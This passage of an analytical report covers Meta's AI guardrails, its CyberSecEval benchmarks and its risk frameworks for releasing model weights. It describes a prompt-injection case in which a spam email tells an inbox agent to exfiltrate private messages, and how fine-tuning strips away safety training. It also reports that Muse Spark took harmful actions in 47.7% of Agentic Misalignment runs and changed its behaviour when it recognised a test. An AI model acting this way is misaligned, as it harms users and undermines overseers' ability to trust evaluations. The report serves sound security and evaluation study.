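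Code Shield's result is less impressive than it looks, because Code Shield finds insecure code with the same detector that scores the test. It is therefore bound to do well, and neither Code Shield nor the test will catch a flaw that the detector's rules miss.

The other guardrails sometimes flag harmless requests. When Llama Guard 3 checked both requests and answers, it wrongly blocked 10% of harmless requests that looked suspicious. Prompt Guard caught 97.5% of jailbreaks but flagged 3.9% of harmless prompts. At that rate, a service receiving a million harmless prompts a day would get 39,000 false alarms. Meta recommended fine-tuning Prompt Guard for each application before using it.

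### LlamaFirewall and the Rule of Two

By 2025, developers were using models as agents that read email, browse the web and run code, which made prompt injection more dangerous. In April that year, Meta released LlamaFirewall, which combines several guardrails for agents. A new version of Prompt Guard looks for jailbreaks and injections, AlignmentCheck looks for signs that an attacker has hijacked the agent's goal, and Code Shield checks the code. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues write that Meta uses LlamaFirewall in its own products.

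LlamaFirewall cut the success rate of attacks from 17.6% to 1.7%, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cybersecurity for Agents*. An attacker who can send thousands of emails may still need only one to work. The developers hoped to extend LlamaFirewall to other dangers, such as unsafe use of tools, according to Help Net Security's *LlamaFirewall*.

Six months later, Meta proposed a rule that doesn't depend on catching attacks at all. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three things an agent might be able to do:

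- process untrustworthy inputs, such as email from strangers
- reach sensitive systems or private data
- change things or communicate with the outside world

Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these abilities in a session. If it needs all three, it must run under human supervision or some other reliable check.

Meta's example is an assistant that manages someone's inbox. A spam email could contain instructions to collect private messages and send them to the attacker, which the assistant can follow only if it has all three abilities. The developer can prevent this by letting the assistant read email only from trusted senders, keeping private data away from it, or making the user approve each message before it goes out.

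This is good advice because it limits the damage even when every filter fails. But it rules out much of what people want from an agent unless someone keeps approving its actions, and Meta admits that users may click through warnings without reading them. Meta also calls prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs", so Willison's guess in 2023 seems to have been right. It credits his idea of a "lethal trifecta" as one of its inspirations.

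### Tests of defence in CyberSecEval 4

The fourth version, in 2025, added tests of how well AI can help defenders. AutoPatchBench, which Meta (2025) released in April, measures how well a model can repair 136 real flaws in C and C++ programs. All were found by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge amounts of random input until it crashes.

Meta tried several models on 113 of the simpler flaws. About 60% of the time, the models produced a patch that compiled and stopped the original crash. Meta then fuzzed the patched program again and compared its behaviour with that of a version a human had fixed. The models produced patches that passed these checks for only 5% to 11% of the flaws.

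Even these results overstated how well the flaws were fixed. Security experts accepted only 5 of the 12 patches from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that had passed every automatic check, so the model fixed about 4% of the 113 flaws. Meta deserves credit for publishing this, because the 60% figure alone would have been misleading.

Those results are now out of date. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* reports that the best coding agents correctly fixed about 71% of 63 flaws in early 2026, compared with 52% for an agent tested in 2025. The flaws differed from those in Meta's test, and the agents were far more capable than Meta's basic patching program, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

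Meta worked with the security company CrowdStrike on the second addition, *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025). It tested models on work from a security operations centre, where analysts watch for attacks. The models answered 609 multiple-choice questions about records of malicious software running, and 588 about reports on real attackers. They got 23–34% of the first set and 43–53% of the second completely right. Random guessing would score below 2% on either set, because a question can have several correct answers and a model must pick exactly those.

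Llama models drafted most of the questions, which might favour Llama, though experts checked and edited every one. Deason and colleagues also warn that multiple choice is an imperfect stand-in for real work. SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* argues that CyberSOCEval, CyberSecEval 3 and similar benchmarks still don't measure what matters to defenders. SentinelOne competes with CrowdStrike, but the criticism is fair because an analyst has to decide what to investigate without a list of possible answers.

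Because Meta published the code, a Microsoft group that included Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, the founder of Microsoft's AI Red Team, was able to find a bug in the malicious-software test. Meta corrected its results in October 2025.

### Use and upkeep in 2026

Researchers still use CyberSecEval. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review from May, calls it the longest-running set of cybersecurity benchmarks for language models. *CAT-RAG* (2026), a paper from October on making AI-written code more secure, uses it as the main benchmark. The paper adds a second benchmark to check whether the code works, which Peng and colleagues had pointed out CyberSecEval does not do. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) uses only the half of CyberSOCEval about attackers, because the records in the other half were too long for the study's models.

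It's harder to tell how many companies use the tools. Meta's undated overview, *Llama Protections*, lists AT&T, Bell Canada and Zendesk as partners in a programme to defend their systems with Meta's newer tools, but gives no results.

It is also unclear whether Meta still maintains the project. In early 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, listed 32 contributors to the code. The last dated sign of maintenance is a November 2025 revision of the CyberSOCEval paper. Meta's developer site still had instructions for Prompt Guard 2 after the company launched its Muse models in 2026, but that doesn't show that Meta was still updating the benchmarks. Saxe and Nikolaidis had both left the project by then.

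## What Meta's leaders said about the risk of releasing weights

Meta's leaders mostly argued that outside scrutiny makes models safer, that Llama added little to existing dangers, and that guardrails would limit misuse. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, made all three arguments in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter he published alongside Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Less than two years later, Meta launched its best model without releasing the weights.

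### Outside scrutiny

In the release section of the *Llama 2* paper, Meta wrote that researchers, civil society, policymakers and companies had to work together to expose the risks of AI, and that collaboration would make models "better and safer". In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed Mozilla's joint statement that public access and scrutiny make technology safer.

In his letter, Zuckerberg makes a narrower argument, distinguishing unintentional harm, such as a model giving bad health advice, from deliberate misuse. He argues that scrutiny helps with unintentional harm. His argument about deliberate misuse depends on governments and large institutions having more computing power than attackers, and so getting more out of similar models.

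In August 2026, Zuckerberg wrote in *The Future is for Everyone*, a long essay on Meta's website, that open systems are more secure partly because people can "easily upgrade to the latest most secure versions". Upgrades do help defenders. When someone finds a flaw in ordinary open-source software, such as a web server, the people who run it install the fix because they want to be safe. But someone who uses Llama to write malware has no reason to update, and Meta can't make them.

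His argument there about biological and chemical weapons has the same problem. He notes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, and suggests that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge. That could work for a model on Meta's own servers, but it would come too late for a model people have already downloaded.

### Marginal risk

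Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond what existing models, search engines and other tools already allow. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made a simple version of the marginal-risk argument to the BBC in July 2023, when he said the models Meta was opening were in many ways "quite stupid". In his letter, Zuckerberg argues more carefully that because models learn from information already on the internet, the starting point should be whether they can do more harm than what people can quickly find with a search engine.

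Meta's testers used that baseline in the Llama 3 weapons study. Meta's *CyberSecEval 3* also compared Llama's skill at phishing with that of rivals such as GPT-4 Turbo.

But rivals keep releasing stronger models, so the baseline keeps rising. Each company can truthfully say that its release adds little danger beyond the last one, while the total danger grows with every round. The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo is also weak because OpenAI can ban a customer who uses its model for phishing, which makes an equally capable Llama more useful to a criminal who expects to get caught.

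The argument is still somewhat persuasive for a single release. If an equally dangerous open model is already on the internet, withholding another one protects almost no one.

### Guardrails

Zuckerberg also claims in his letter that Llama, used with safety systems such as Llama Guard, would probably be safer than closed models. LeCun had put more emphasis on stopping dangerous information from spreading. He told The New York Times in May 2023 that this is possible, but that nobody can prevent people from creating such information.

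LeCun's point holds reasonably well for propaganda, which has to spread through a platform like Facebook to do damage, but poorly for exploits or weapon designs, which people can use in private.

*CyberSecEval 3* recommends guardrails for "benevolently hosted" models, meaning models run by someone who wants to prevent harm. An attacker with a private copy can leave out the guardrails and fine-tune the model to undo its safety training.

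Meta's newer products depend even more on protections outside the model, which don't come with downloaded weights. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026), a vice president at Meta, describes the company's personal agent, which runs on Meta's cloud. Separate models and classifiers inspect the agent's inputs and outputs, and a component called Sentinel, which the agent can't override, checks every interaction with the outside world. Sheasha writes that the classifiers are important for controlling "frontier risk".

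### The Frontier AI Framework

In May 2024 Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which companies promised to identify the level of risk they would find intolerable. Meta responded in February 2025 with its *Frontier AI Framework*. Version 1.1 (Meta, 2025) covers two domains, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Meta's staff, with outside experts where needed, describe a catastrophe and the "threat scenarios" that could lead to it, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-defended company. They then test how much a model would help someone carry out each scenario.

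Under Meta's rules, a catastrophe counts only if it is plausible, devastating, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it with existing tools. With this last condition, Meta made the marginal-risk argument part of its rules.

According to a footnote, the science of evaluation could not provide "definitive quantitative metrics for uplift". Senior managers made the final judgement, so in practice they decided what counted as "significant uplift".

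The Center for AI Policy called Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release a "refreshing concession", but criticised the framework for covering only misuse. The framework had no test for a model that escapes its developers' control.

Meta replaced the framework on April 8, 2026, the day it launched Muse Spark. The new version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control as a third domain and changes what happens at each level of risk:

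| Level | 2025 framework | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta can't reduce the risk: stop development | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment would uniquely enable one and Meta can't reduce the risk: develop with mitigations |
| High | Model gives significant uplift: do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario: deploy with mitigations |
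| Moderate or lower | No significant uplift: release | No substantial contribution: deploy |

The change from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations" is a smaller retreat than the labels suggest. The old rules already told Meta to reduce a high-risk model's risk to moderate, after which it could release the model. The new rules require safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate before deployment. They also classify more models as critical, because a model no longer has to be the essential factor in an attack to count.

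But the new labels make deployment the normal outcome, and Meta's example of an adequate safeguard is weak. On BioTIER, a set of questions that could help someone develop a biological weapon, a model passes if it refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% under typical adversarial attacks. A model could therefore pass even if those attacks succeeded 60% of the time. Meta calls the figures illustrative and says it may raise them for more capable models.

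Meta partly fixed the problem of a baseline that shifts as other AI models are released. It now counts a catastrophe as "net new" if people couldn't cause it without general-purpose AI, so Meta can no longer justify a dangerous release by pointing to a rival's. But the definition of an uplift study still allows the control group to use "existing AI models". If that group has a strong open model, a dangerous new model could show no uplift.

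The most useful addition is Meta's promise that, before openly releasing a model's weights, it will consider attackers who can retrain the model and will train a test version in the dangerous skills to see how capable it could become. The CyberSecEval team had skipped that kind of training for Llama 3.

### The closed Muse Spark

By July 2025, Zuckerberg had signalled a change. In a post on what he calls "personal superintelligence", he wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of advanced AI, as Nolan reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* (2025). Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 and kept its weights private.

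Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated April 28, twenty days after the launch, although Meta had summarised the findings on launch day. The report is far more detailed than anything Meta published about Llama 4. Meta rated the model's chemical and biological risk "high" before safeguards. The model scored well above human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and Meta found direct evidence of skills that could help someone acquire, produce or release a harmful agent.

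Meta then added systems to refuse dangerous questions, deter persistent misuse and look for suspicious patterns of use over time. It lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" and launched the model. The hosted system refused or safely answered 98% of the BioTIER questions, compared with 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

That is a strong result for a chatbot, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if Meta released the weights. Meta tested the complete Meta AI service, including protections outside the model. The report also excludes "malicious fine-tuning scenarios" because users had no access to the weights. That was reasonable for a closed launch, but it means the April rating doesn't support an open one.

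Some of the weapons tests also suggest a problem with the marginal-risk argument. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on the practical obstacles to an attack. The best of the three scored lower than Muse Spark on chemical threats (53.3 against 66.7), higher on biological threats (56.3 against 50.0), and the same on carrying out the operation (92.0). By the reasoning Meta used for Llama, releasing Muse Spark would have added little to those dangers. Meta still rated the model high risk, which seems right, because people can also use an existing open model to do harm.

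Meta rated cybersecurity risk as moderate or lower. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a standard hacking test, on the first attempt, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93%. Muse Spark completed none of the ten attack scenarios in a harder test.

The loss-of-control results are more worrying. On the Agentic Misalignment test, Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7% of the time, while two of the three rival models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, took none. Meta's new framework gives 50% as an example of the most it would accept from a model with certain advanced abilities, which is a lenient limit when two rivals scored zero. Meta published that limit on the day of the launch, so it probably knew roughly how Muse Spark had scored when it chose the number.

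The testing company Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any other model the company had seen. Meta checked 20 evaluations and found that this recognition had affected the model's behaviour in three, none of which measured dangerous capabilities or informed the launch decision.

### Opening weights again

On the day Muse Spark launched, Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta released the first of these, Muse Glimmer, on August 10. It has 30 billion parameters and fits on a personal computer with a single consumer graphics card, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026).

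Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) lists the licence as Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that doesn't restrict what people use the model for. Llama 2 came with an acceptable use policy, which would be unlikely to stop a criminal but gave Meta grounds to object to misuse.

Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone* on the same day. He argued that everyone should have superintelligence precisely because it would be powerful, and no longer cited the weakness of the models, as Clegg had. He said that one person with a cybersecurity superintelligence could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to repair their systems.

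This assumes that defenders can act about as fast as attackers. An attacker needs only one security hole, while a hospital has to find and fix them all, often on old equipment that it can't easily update. Zuckerberg partly accepts the problem, since he proposes that AI companies give the government early versions of new models and engineers to help protect critical systems. The assumption is much weaker for biology, because people could gain the ability to design a pathogen without having a vaccine against it. He admits that governments would need to approve treatments faster.

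One critic, Anthony Aguirre, runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause in advanced AI. He pointed out that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times, according to Chan and Ortutay (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. Another critic, Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, agreed with Zuckerberg that open models matter for defence, but objected that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's models.

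Zuckerberg also promised that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and check each model against them. Until then, the framework had left those decisions to a director of alignment and risk and to the chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who also runs the division that builds the models. The new arrangement is an improvement, but Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes and so has the final say over who sits on the board.

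Meta released a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, on October 15. It has 816 billion parameters and can run on a high-end Apple desktop computer, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta said it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds of the company's risk framework, Chen reported in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026).

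Fine-tuning can undo extra safety training, so such training offers limited reassurance. The important evidence is how dangerous the model became when Meta's testers tried to retrain it, which the framework requires them to examine. The framework also requires Meta to update its published safety report promptly when it releases the weights of a model it had kept closed.

### Safety reasons and commercial ones

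Zuckerberg was open about Meta's business interests in his 2024 letter. He wrote that Meta didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed platform, as it had on Apple's, and that giving Llama away wouldn't hurt revenue because Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models.

By 2026 that had changed. Meta had begun to prioritise models it could keep proprietary and charge for, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision*. Zuckerberg's essay describes an auction through which people will pay for extra computing power. A company that sells access to its best model would lose money by releasing its weights, even if the model were safe.

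Two days before Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, Axios reported that the company would release closed versions first, for safety and competitive reasons, and open ones later. In the August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would resume open releases "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running". This suggests that the pause had as much to do with rebuilding the company's AI division as with safety.

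Meta's later choices fit either motive. In early September, it released Muse Spark 1.3 and wouldn't say whether it would release the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Constantin adds that the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models doesn't cover frontier models, so opening one would gain Meta little under European law. In October, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open but kept the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. Wang cited security and performance in discussing Meta's approach (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

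A company might keep its most capable model closed out of caution or because it wants to sell it. Better evidence of caution would be a case where Meta gave up money for safety, for example by keeping closed a model it had no plans to charge for.

### The gap in hacking ability

Open models are getting better at hacking regardless of what Meta decides. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that they trailed the best closed models by about half a year. After a closed model first shows a new hacking ability, defenders therefore have roughly that long before anyone can download a model with the same ability and run it without supervision. Meta can shorten that period by releasing a stronger model, but it can't lengthen it much alone, because other companies release weights too.

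The Chinese company Moonshot tried a different approach that month with its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would have less dangerous knowledge for an attacker to unlock. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

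Removing the material is more promising than training a model to refuse, because an attacker then has to teach the model something new instead of just removing its refusals. But the effect was small, probably because much of hacking is ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted the model to do well. An attacker could also collect the missing material and train the model on it.
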